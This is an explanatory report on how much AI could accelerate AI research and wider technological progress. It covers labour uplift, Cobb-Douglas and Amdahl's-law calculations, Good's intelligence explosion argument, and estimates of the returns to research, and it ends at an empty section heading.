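# How much AI could speed up research, technology and politics

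## What it means to say that AI makes progress ten times faster

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already do part of the work of research, especially research on AI itself. They now write most of the code inside the companies that build them, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026; R&D is research and development). Some researchers and forecasters expect this help to make progress several times faster than it is today, or even ten times faster or more. These numbers are speedup factors, which measure how many times faster something advances than it did in a stated earlier period.

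At ten times today's pace, a year's progress would take about five weeks, a decade's would take a year and a century's would take a decade. OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 about four years later, in early 2023. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes the best models of 2019 as barely coherent, and those of early 2023 as able to answer questions fluently and with more general knowledge than any living person. At ten times the pace, the same improvement would take about five months.

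The arithmetic works for anything that advances, so "ten times faster" is unclear unless it specifies what is speeding up. People who talk about AI and speed mean at least six different things, and one of them can speed up tenfold while another speeds up twofold or not at all.

### Six things that can speed up

Suppose a researcher at an AI company has an idea for a cheaper way to train a language model. An AI system writes the code for a first test in three minutes instead of the hour the researcher would have needed, so that one task goes twenty times faster. This kind of speedup is the easiest to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much faster the whole project goes, because the researcher still has to pick the idea, wait for the test to run and work out what the result means.

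Labour uplift covers all of a researcher's work. It is the factor by which researchers would have to speed up their own work, without AI, to match what they get done with it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) compares an uplift of ten to every researcher living in a time warp bubble, where they think, read and type ten times faster and get through ten days for each day that passes outside. This is different from having a team of ten, because ten people do not get ten times as much done per hour as one.

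The computers outside the bubble still run at their usual speed, and researchers need them to test ideas. So software progress, meaning improvement in AI from better algorithms, data and methods with computing power held fixed, speeds up by less than the researchers do. Overall AI progress, which also counts computing power, speeds up by even less if computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Cotra roughly estimates that doubling the pace of overall AI progress requires software progress to run perhaps two and a half to three times faster. Once the faster pace has lasted some months, that requires a labour uplift of around ten, a number Cotra calls very uncertain. Two people could therefore correctly report a tenfold and a twofold speedup at the same company in the same month, if one means labour uplift and the other means overall AI progress.

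A fifth quantity is technological progress in the world at large, which MacAskill and Moorhouse take to include new technologies, feats of engineering, scientific breakthroughs and other intellectual advances. They expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science more than drug development or particle physics, where experiments are slow or expensive. AI progress could therefore become ten times faster without medical progress doing so. Even if AI progress continues at its present pace, the number of AI systems able to do research could grow enough to speed up other fields a great deal.

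Political decisions don't necessarily speed up when technology does. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the results of the final-stage trials came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest this may be because the agency has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If technology advanced ten times faster and the rule stayed the same, those 15 days would bring as much technological change as about five months did before.

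### Where AI progress comes from

A company makes a language model by running a learning algorithm over a very large body of data, using many chips at once. A single run can take three months or more. The amount of calculation in a run is called its training compute. MacAskill and Moorhouse use an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.5 a year since 2010.

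Better algorithms get better performance from the same amount of computing. Researchers find them largely by experiment, changing something and training a model, usually a small one, to see whether it does better. These experiments also take computing power. On the same estimates, the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. Progress also depends on data. AI developers have relied heavily on text from the internet and demonstrations by human experts. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check an answer, models now also learn from their own successful attempts. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use a better algorithm or model in its own research almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction first.

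Effective compute combines hardware and software progress in one measure by multiplying training compute by the efficiency gains from software. With the figures above, it grows by a factor of 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 each year. A model with 13.5 times the effective compute of last year's should perform as well as one trained with last year's methods and 13.5 times as much compute.

Because these quantities compound, making progress ten times faster increases the yearly gain by far more than ten times. If software progress now cuts the compute needed to a third each year, then at ten times the pace it would do so every five weeks, a reduction by a factor of about 59,000 over a year. If software sped up this much while training compute kept growing 4.5-fold a year, effective compute would go from about 3.8 doublings a year to about 18, so overall AI progress would be a little under five times faster.

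Calculations like this need a good estimate of current software progress, and nobody has one. *The Closing Window* (2026) lists estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached the same capability with less compute, and found that the compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 a year, with a median around ten. The researchers considered this method quite unreliable.

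An earlier estimate was that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured the contribution of the period's main innovations by removing them from small models, and took figures for the others from the literature. Together, these accounted for a gain of less than 100 times. Much of the rest seems to come from algorithms whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. If so, an algorithm has no single efficiency gain that holds at every scale, and part of what looks like software progress depended on compute growing at the same time. This matters for any forecast in which software improves rapidly while computing power stays constant.

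(The term has a second meaning. In the economic model of *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), effective compute is the AI research work that a given stock of computers can supply. Here it always means the first thing.)

### Why a faster pace is hard to keep up

Each further advance needs more research than the last, which economists call diminishing returns. The standard evidence comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If ideas were as easy to find as ever, a constant number of researchers would produce constant growth.

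In the United States, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth across the economy has declined somewhat, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth where it is. The pattern is similar for computer chips. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

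Chips are in one way the encouraging case, however, because research became only slightly harder with each step forward, and that is what matters for a speedup. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research productivity fell by 7%, so research productivity fell by only about 0.2% for each 1% of improvement. For the economy as a whole, it fell by more than 3% for each 1% of improvement. Fields differ enormously in this respect, so a figure from one is a poor guide to another.

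In any field, faster progress uses up the easier ideas faster. In the equation that Bloom and colleagues fit to their data, making US productivity growth ten times faster would take ten times the research effort at the start. To sustain that pace, the effort would then have to double about every 16 months instead of every 13 years. An AI system that gave every researcher a permanent tenfold uplift and then stopped improving would therefore produce a burst of progress followed by a slowdown. Some of the historical decline in research productivity may have other causes. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may spend more on research that merely defends their market position, but they found research productivity falling almost everywhere they looked.

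### The part that stays slow

Another limit comes from steps that AI does not speed up at all. The computer designer Gene Amdahl (1967) argued against colleagues who hoped to make computers faster by linking many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary use were housekeeping, which the machine had to do in sequence. Engineers might halve that share but could hardly cut it to a third of its size, so the whole would run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors worked on the rest.

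The general rule, which later writers named Amdahl's law, is a short formula. If a share *f* of the original time becomes *s* times faster and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Take a project of 100 days, and let AI do 90 days' worth of it instantly. Ten days are left. The project is ten times faster, and no further improvement in the AI's speed at those tasks will make it eleven. If the AI does the same 90 days' work merely ten times faster, the project takes 19 days and the speedup is only a little over five. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in chip design, works through a humbler case: an AI that makes a fifth of the job twenty times faster makes the whole job 1.235 times faster. The slow remainder is the bottleneck, a step or input that AI does not speed up and that therefore limits the speed of the whole.

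Amdahl's law assumes a fixed job whose steps follow one another, and research is only partly like that. People can overlap steps or find a way to skip the slow one. They can also use the extra speed to work on more problems instead of finishing one sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) raises this last possibility as an objection to its own more pessimistic model. Amdahl himself granted that engineers had overcome one obstacle after another. The law gives the maximum speedup for work as people now organise it, and that maximum changes if they reorganise the work.

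### From Good's argument to today's claims

People expected AI to greatly speed up science long before today's systems existed. In his essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), the British mathematician I. J. Good described building a machine as intelligent as a very able person, teaching it how it works and asking it to design a better one. He predicted that this would lead to an "explosive development in science", by which he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", with medicine making giant strides every month. His guess for the date was 1978. An associate editor of the volume added a note that some problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would need a very long time to make headway.

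Good gave the argument its famous form in 1965, in a passage that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes at length. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. Good argued that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

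Good's argument doesn't establish how fast machines would improve. As Ord notes, Good assumes without saying so that the step can repeat, with each machine building the next, and he doesn't mention how long each round takes or whether each gain is as large as the last. Later computer scientists, including Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and then Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, wrote equations for the process. Depending on details such as the length of each round and the size of each gain, the gains could escalate, raise the speed of progress by only a fixed multiple, or fizzle out. Only the first is an explosion in Good's sense. A speedup factor on its own doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, because it could describe a moment in any of them.

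Today's claims come in three main forms. The first is about overall AI progress. Chan and colleagues, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and staff of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, consider whether years of it could fit into months. The second is about the world at large. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. The third is a forecast of decades of medical progress in a few years, similar to one that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made for biology. The first claim could be true and the third false if clinical trials turned out to be the bottleneck.

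### Faster than when, and for how long

A claim that progress has sped up needs to state the period used for comparison. A company that doubles its pace two years in a row can truthfully report a factor of two or four, depending on which year it compares itself with. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace, but even careful accounts differ on what the earlier period was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives it as March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra gives it as the twelve months before October 2025. The claim also needs to state the cause, since more hardware or staff can raise the pace too.

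Duration matters just as much. At ten times the usual pace, a month yields ten months of progress and a decade yields a century's worth. Diminishing returns make a short burst easier to achieve than a long run, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. A forecast can easily specify both the speedup and its duration. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study in which forecasters were asked how likely it was that AI would advance as far in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024, which would mean three times the pace, sustained for two years.

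## How faster researchers translate into faster AI progress

A labour uplift produces a smaller speedup in software progress, and a still smaller one in overall AI progress. A short calculation shows how much smaller each speedup is. It describes a single moment and takes the labour uplift as given, so it leaves out the possibility that better AI then makes researchers even faster.

### From labour uplift to overall progress

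Economists often use a Cobb-Douglas function to describe output that needs more than one input. Applied to AI research, it gives the speed of software progress as

Lᵃ × C¹⁻ᵃ

where L is the labour uplift and C is the factor by which computing power for experiments exceeds what the company would otherwise have had. The power a, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much depends on labour. If it is 0.5, then 1% more labour makes software progress about 0.5% faster. The two powers add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. With equal powers, doubling the pace through labour alone takes four times the labour.

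Nobody has measured these powers well. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt assigns labour a power of 0.55 and compute a power of 0.45, but considers a labour power as low as 0.3 or as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible.

Getting from software to overall AI progress takes a weighted average. If software supplies a share s of baseline progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, overall progress runs

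s × (software speedup) + (1 − s)

times as fast as before. Redwood Research puts the software share at about two thirds, while Davidson, in *Speed-up calculator*, works an example with a half. The growth rates used earlier, 3-fold a year for software and 4.5-fold for training compute, imply 42%.

By Redwood Research's figures, a fourfold labour uplift makes software progress about 2.15 times faster and overall progress about 1.75 times faster. The same uplift would make overall progress only 1.3 times faster if the exponent on labour were 0.3, and slightly more than twice as fast if it were 0.7.

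### Working back from a doubling

Cotra works backwards from METR's finding that the pace of Anthropic's overall progress has about doubled. If training compute grows as before, the whole speedup must come from software. Software progress must then be 2.5 times as fast if it accounts for two thirds of baseline progress, or three times as fast if it accounts for half. Cotra widens the range to between two and three because the size of the overall speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain. If labour and compute have equal exponents, the labour uplift is the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9.

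That would be enough on the first day. After that, the company uses up the easier ideas faster, while its human workforce grows at about the old rate, so the uplift from AI has to keep rising to hold the new pace. In an invented example, a company has to double its research effort every year to keep its software improving steadily. If software progress runs twice as fast for six months, the labour uplift needed rises from 4 to 8. If it runs three times as fast over the same period, the uplift needed rises from 9 to 36. Cotra allows for this effect by judgement and arrives at the figure of about ten.

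Cotra points out that this is surprisingly close to informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift from internal models at about 12. The match is weak support, since the calculation could have produced anything from 4 to several dozen, and people can badly misjudge their own speedup. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, recalls a 2025 METR trial in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Kwa attributes part of that error to the developers' inexperience with AI tools, which Anthropic's staff don't share.

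Other estimates of the uplift needed to double overall progress vary widely. Redwood Research calculates 5.3 at the outset, and reports that a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, implies around 8. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an uplift of 4, based on a survey, and estimated that doubling progress would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40. Greenblatt found this estimate hard to believe, but the formula gives 39 if the power on labour is 0.3 and software supplies half of baseline progress.

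All these numbers also depend on what else changed. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) read METR's report as implying that AI alone made progress 1.7 times faster. With equal powers and a software share of one half, this estimate lowers the initial labour uplift from 9 to slightly under 6.

Extra computing power for experiments would lower the required uplift further. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If Anthropic did so, AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to less than half. In the formula, an uplift of two to three would then be enough, because labour and compute would have grown together. However, Tadepalli infers the extra compute from incentives. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR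 report*, takes the opposite view, that labour had accelerated but compute growth had not.

### Eight times the code

Researchers' output is easier to measure than how much AI speeds up their work. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's shared software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

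Kwa tried to work out how much of the eightfold increase is real. The people Kwa asked typically thought coding had taken up about half of researchers' time before AI. The Cobb-Douglas function applies again, this time with code and everything else as the two inputs. If AI helps only with code, the labour uplift is eight raised to the power of one half, or 2.83.

The eightfold increase in code helps answer the concern that this result depends on how easily code can replace other work. It rules out the case where researchers need the two in fixed proportions. In that case, they would have no use for more than twice the code, because however fast coding became, they could at most double their other work by spending all their time on it.

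Uplift changes little between that extreme and the case where code easily replaces other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers spend the time they save on other work. To produce eight times the code in only 17% of their time, they must code about 23 times faster, and their uplift is 2.75. If code is a good substitute, they produce the same eightfold increase by spending 95% of their time coding at only 4.2 times their old speed, and their uplift is 3.07.

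The uplift depends on whether a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. AI may speed up routine code more than the code on which an experiment's validity depends, which Kwa estimates would lower the uplift to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI also tends to use more lines for the same job. In METR's trial, the ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines with it. Correcting for a value in the middle of that range lowers the uplift to about two.

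Researchers also write things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool that draws a diagram of all the tasks in a project. Kwa's method treats how researchers spend their time as evidence of what is valuable, so if they write more code because it has become fun, the method counts the extra coding as valuable research.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the analysis. The true figure could also be higher, because AI probably helps with other work too. If AI made that work 1.3 times faster, the 2.83 figure would rise to 3.2.

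Kwa then uses Greenblatt's exponents to estimate that an uplift of 2.83 makes software progress 1.77 times faster, and that doubling the pace of software progress would take an uplift of about 3.5. Training compute accounts for a third of overall AI progress. Including it, the eightfold increase in code behind the 2.83 uplift makes overall progress only about 1.5 times faster, and doubling the pace of overall progress would take an uplift of 5.3.

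### What tenfold progress would take

If software accounts for half of baseline progress and training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve 19 times faster for overall progress to run ten times faster, because 0.5 × 19 + 0.5 = 10. If the pace of software progress scales with the square root of research labour, researchers would have to do 19 squared, or about 360, times as much work, which is roughly a year's work every day.

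The table shows the labour uplift needed for tenfold overall progress. That uplift depends on the software share and, far more, on the exponent on labour.

| Software's share of baseline progress | Software speedup needed | Uplift if power on labour is 0.7 | Power 0.55 | Power 0.5 | Power 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% | 22 | 84 | 280 | 500 | 31,000 |
| 50% | 19 | 67 | 210 | 360 | 18,000 |
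| 67% | 14.5 | 46 | 130 | 210 | 7,400 |

Raising the software share from its lowest value to its highest cuts the required uplift by a factor of two to four, while raising the power from 0.3 to 0.7 cuts it by a factor of more than a hundred. Greenblatt considers both powers somewhat plausible, so it is not yet clear whether tenfold progress needs researchers to be dozens or thousands of times faster. Greenblatt also trusts the formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and every figure in the table exceeds that.

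More compute for experiments would greatly reduce the labour uplift needed. If labour and compute are raised to equal powers, the uplift multiplied by the increase in compute has to reach about 360, so a company with ten times the compute would need an uplift of only about 36.

Sustaining the pace is much harder than reaching it. For the hypothetical company that has to double its research effort every year, one month at 19 times the usual pace of software progress would raise the required uplift eightfold, from about 360 to about 2,900. The company could keep that up only if its researchers were rapidly getting better.

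Forethought, a research organisation, estimated that once AI could do all of AI research, software would progress at 2 to 32 times its 2020–2024 pace, with a median of 8. If software supplies half of baseline progress, the median makes overall progress 4.5 times as fast. Tenfold overall progress would require software to progress 19 times as fast, which is within the range but well above the median.

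### Arguing from slower researchers

No company has had researchers hundreds of times faster than today's, so there is no direct evidence of what they would achieve. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025), Greenblatt and Lifland instead ask how much would be lost if researchers were much slower. They compare three imaginary companies that each have the same total computing power, equivalent to using one H100, an AI chip, for ten million years.

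| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | The median at a leading AI company | A mix, as at leading companies now | The level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company has 200,000 AI researchers, each working 50 times faster than a human, for one calendar year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything the slow company achieved. The step up from the normal company to the automated one is at least as large as the step down to the slow one, so they expect automation to make software progress at least ten times faster, with a best guess of about twenty. Anyone who thinks the slow company would make far less progress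 than the normal one, but that automation would change little, has to explain why the two steps would have such different effects.

If software accounts for half of AI progress, speeding up software progress 20 times makes overall progress 10.5 times faster. The tenfold case would therefore look roughly like the automated company.

The guess agrees fairly well with the Cobb-Douglas formula. Greenblatt and Lifland discount the extra staff heavily, because large groups duplicate work and are hard to coordinate. After this discount, 50 times the speed and 50 times the staff give a labour uplift of about 160, before counting the staff's higher quality. By the formula, software progress would then be 13 times faster if the powers are equal, and less than five times faster if the power on labour is 0.3.

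The inference fails if losing labour hurts more than gaining it helps. Greenblatt and Lifland give the example of a wheat field, where a hundredth of the water would ruin the crop but a hundred times the water would add little. Suppose half of a research project's time goes to researchers' work and half to running experiments, with no overlap. By Amdahl's law, making the researchers 150 times slower makes the project about 75 times slower, but making them 150 times faster doesn't quite double its speed. The Cobb-Douglas formula with equal powers instead gives a factor of about 12 in both directions. So a strong belief that the slow company would be crippled fits a severe bottleneck at least as well as it fits a large speedup from automation.

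Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in about twelve years without any one input becoming the only one that mattered. They also imagine aliens who are 50 times slower than humans but have the same computers. These aliens could likewise argue that working at human speed would add little because they already had all the labour they could use, and they would be wrong. Unless humans know specifically where the limit is, they have no better reason than the aliens to assume they have reached it.

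One commenter on *Slow corporations* objected that AI companies have adapted their methods to their current mix of labour and compute. The slow company has 625,000 chips for each researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary training run. A company that had always worked under those conditions would have automated more of its experiments and found ways to train models in a day. Some of the slow company's trouble therefore comes from the sudden change, and the automated company, which has 50 years to adapt, gets no comparable boost from it.

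Another commenter doubted that growth in computing power proves much, because the number of experiments near the largest feasible scale has not grown with it. Some advances, such as models that reason before they answer, may have been impossible to discover on models the size of GPT-2. Greenblatt replied that a company short of compute could aim for smaller models and run many experiments near that size. Greenblatt roughly estimated that the company would give up gains worth a little over four years of algorithmic progress.

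Asking researchers directly about the speedup avoids the question of symmetry. AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress* considered having 30 copies of each person, all working at 30 times normal speed. They expected progress to become 2 to 20 times faster. Most said the main limit was the time needed to run experiments, and one said a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

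Davidson considers the recent doubling at Anthropic to be evidence against the strongest bottleneck views. If researchers' work and experiments happened one after the other and each took up half the time, software progress could at most double, however fast the researchers' work became, and overall progress could be at most 1.5 times faster. A doubling caused mostly by AI labour would rule out a bottleneck that strong, but not one that takes effect later, which Davidson considers the most plausible kind. For example, if experiments took up a tenth of the time, software progress could speed up at most tenfold and overall progress 5.5-fold, so a company that had doubled its pace would still be well short of the limit.

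## When AI improves AI: whether the speedup feeds on itself

So far this report has treated the labour uplift as fixed. But AI research is unusual in that the systems it produces can do the research. A better AI system adds to the workforce, the larger workforce builds an even better one, and the process repeats. A modest speedup grows into a large one on its own if each round of improvement comes faster than the last, and fades if each round takes longer.

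### How many researchers one company could run

Chan and colleagues estimate how large this workforce could be once AI can do research as well as human experts. AI systems read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in attempts lasting up to eight hours, so Chan and colleagues count 500,000 tokens as one researcher's working day. At that rate, ten trillion tokens a day would match the work of 20 million researchers. With a tenfold margin of error either way, the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading companies employ.

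The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. But Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) notes that the first AI to match human experts might have to think for thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one, in which case 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. This would probably delay the large workforce only briefly, because running a model of a given ability keeps getting cheaper. Chan and colleagues expect that even the current pace of efficiency gains would expand a fully automated workforce a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

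### Fizzle or explosion

In Forethought's toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers make AI twice as efficient. After two months, the same computers can run two AI researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months to write the six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write the 18. Progress slows because the number of papers needed triples each time, while the number of researchers only doubles.

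Now suppose each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before. The first again takes two months, but the second takes a month and a half and the third a little over a month. At that rate, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. That can't happen, so the model has to break down before then, but progress keeps accelerating until it does. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the doublings speed up only if the work needed for each one grows by a smaller factor than the workforce does.

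Even if the speedup fizzles out, progress can be fast. If AI software takes a month to double when AI takes over the research, and each later doubling takes 35% longer than the last, the software still improves about 30-fold in under a year. Forethought says this is roughly comparable to how much the best AI systems now improve in a year from hardware and software together.

### The condition for acceleration

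The growth equation that Chan and colleagues use puts this in general terms. If A is the quality of AI software and E is the amount of effective research labour, software improves at the speed

dA/dt = A^(1 − β) × E^λ

The number λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower when researchers duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. The number β (beta) measures how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed workforce improves software by the same percentage every month. If β is 1, the same workforce adds the same absolute amount every month, so the percentage gain shrinks.

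In most fields, researchers are people, and their number doesn't depend much on how good the technology is. But once AI does all the research, better software can increase the number of researchers. If software becomes twice as efficient, each AI researcher needs half the computing power, so the company can run twice as many. Research labour (E) is then proportional to software quality (A), or E = kA for some constant k. Better software can also make each AI more capable instead of reducing the computing power it needs. Chan and colleagues use the same formula for that case, but acknowledge that capability gains may not translate so neatly into numbers of researchers.

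Replacing E with kA gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1 + λ − β)

where c is another constant, equal to k^λ. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software, c × A^(λ − β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as software improves, so progress speeds up. If they are equal, software grows at a steady percentage rate, and if λ is smaller, growth slows.

Researchers usually state this condition in terms of the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. Progress accelerates if r is above 1. r is also the number of times software doubles when total research to date doubles. In the toy model, r is about 0.6 in the case that fizzles and 1.7 in the one that explodes.

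Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, but here r always means the ratio λ/β. The two are easy to confuse because both have their tipping point at 1, and they can be nearly equal when β is close to 1. But they generally differ. If λ is 0.8 and β is 0.4, the ratio is 2 and Ord's r is 1.4.

Ord also points out that a model in which A measures efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with each AI no more intelligent than before. He treats this as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent whenever that was more productive. But it means nobody has yet modelled the intelligence explosion Good had in mind.

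The equation also allows progress to accelerate only in a way that would reach infinity at a definite date if nothing intervened. Ord shows that this comes from the choice of equation. If the growth rate instead rose in proportion to the logarithm of A, software would outpace any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Evidence that progress is accelerating is therefore not enough to show that it would reach infinity at a definite date, which would also require the time from one AI system to its successor to shrink towards zero.

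### How long a tenfold speedup would take

Chan and colleagues calculate how long it would take after full automation for progress to become ten times faster. Averaging estimates for three areas of AI research gives them a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, a difference of 0.39. Each doubling of software then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes only 76% as long. Growth becomes ten times faster after about 8.5 doublings, when software is about 370 times better than at the start.

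For the length of the first doubling, they use an estimate that better software now halves the compute needed for training every 4.5 months. They round 8.5 doublings up to nine and add up the times:

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) / (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

A continuous version of the calculation makes it easier to see what the answer depends on. In the growth equation, the reciprocal of the growth rate falls by λ − β every month. It has to fall by nine tenths for progress to become ten times faster, so the time needed is

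t = 0.9 / (g × (λ − β))

where g is the growth rate at the start. A pace that would double software every 4.5 months corresponds to a g of 0.154 a month.

| Gap between λ and β | Months until progress is ten times faster | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 58 | 10 billion-fold |
| 0.39 | 15 | 370-fold |
| 1.0 | 6 | 10-fold |

The middle row gives 15 months instead of 17 because the formula uses 4.5 months as the time the first doubling would take at the starting pace. Progress speeds up during that doubling, so it takes only 3.9 months. Chan and colleagues treat 4.5 months as the time the first doubling actually takes, which makes every later doubling longer in proportion.

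The software improvement required, shown in the last column, matters as much as the number of months. With a gap of 0.1, software would have to become ten billion times better on the same computers before progress was ten times faster. If that much improvement isn't possible, progress will never become ten times faster, even though r is above 1.

The result also depends on the starting pace. If software improves threefold a year, as in the earlier examples, the 15 months become 25. But the calculation starts from today's pace, which assumes that replacing thousands of human researchers with millions of AI researchers makes no immediate difference. If full automation made software progress eight times faster on the first day, which is Forethought's median estimate, going from eight times to ten would take less than two weeks.

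A λ of 1.40 is suspiciously high. It implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Ord explains that λ is at most 1 in the theory behind the equation. Lowering λ to 1 while keeping r the same doesn't change the result much. The gap narrows to 0.28, and the wait lengthens from 15 months to 21.

A more serious doubt is whether any fixed λ can hold over such a range. The equation implies that going from 100 million researchers to 200 million speeds up progress by the same proportion as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that this is implausible, because extra researchers help only if they can divide the work into useful tasks, do them at the same time and combine the results. It still concludes that automating research will probably produce a technological explosion. Chan and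 colleagues add that economists have tested such equations on technologies growing by a few percent a year, far more slowly than in an intelligence explosion.

### Estimating the returns to research

Researchers estimate r by comparing how quickly software has improved with how quickly the effort behind it has grown. In computer vision, one of the better-studied cases, the research group Epoch AI found that the efficiency of training image-recognition systems doubled about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Using the number of researchers in the field as a measure of effort, Epoch AI estimated r at 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4.

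Forethought collects similar estimates for other kinds of software. Epoch AI's central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing AI learns from data, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Forethought also estimates, much more roughly, an r of 4 for algorithms in general, because the typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year while the number of programmers and computer science graduates in the United States grew by about 7% a year.

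Chan and colleagues take their figures from Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which gives central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three areas of AI research. The 90% credible intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. If the model is right, each has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Two of the three include values at which progress would fizzle. Ho and Whitfill think the data and assumptions behind the debate are less reliable than most people realise, and argue that experiments are the best way to improve on them.

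The largest problem is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years. This gave researchers more compute for experiments, and some of their best ideas, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, help far more in large training runs than in small ones. If researchers couldn't have made part of the measured software progress on fixed hardware, the estimates of r are too high because they attribute that part to research alone.

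The error needn't be large to matter. With the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use in their calculation, the loop stops accelerating if growth in compute caused a little over a quarter of the doublings in software. The share could easily be that large, because the main innovations that Gundlach and colleagues studied account for fewer than half of the estimated doublings, and much of the rest seems to depend on larger training runs.

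Other omissions make r look too low. Most estimates cover only the first and longest phase of training, leaving out later training and the tools that let models act as agents. They also miss some of the value of greater capability. One genius may be able to do what even a huge number of mediocre researchers can't, so software that makes AI more capable could be worth more than the same gain in efficiency. Forethought guesses that correcting either omission could raise the estimate of r by up to a factor of two.

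Mismeasuring research effort can bias estimates of r in either direction. Ho and Whitfill count the people who have published papers in a field, which leaves out ideas borrowed from neighbouring fields. If those fields grew faster than the one being counted, true effort grew faster than the data show, and r is lower than estimated. If they grew more slowly, r is higher than estimated.

After allowing for the missing gains, Forethought puts r at about 1 to 4, then lowers this to about 0.5 to 2 because hardware would not be growing in an explosion driven by software alone. The lower end applies if progress requires large experiments, and the upper end if improvements that need less compute, such as better tools and instructions for existing models, can contribute a lot. An r above 1 looks somewhat more likely than not, but the correction for compute is a matter of judgement and is big enough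 to move r from above 1 to below it.

### How much progress could fit into a year

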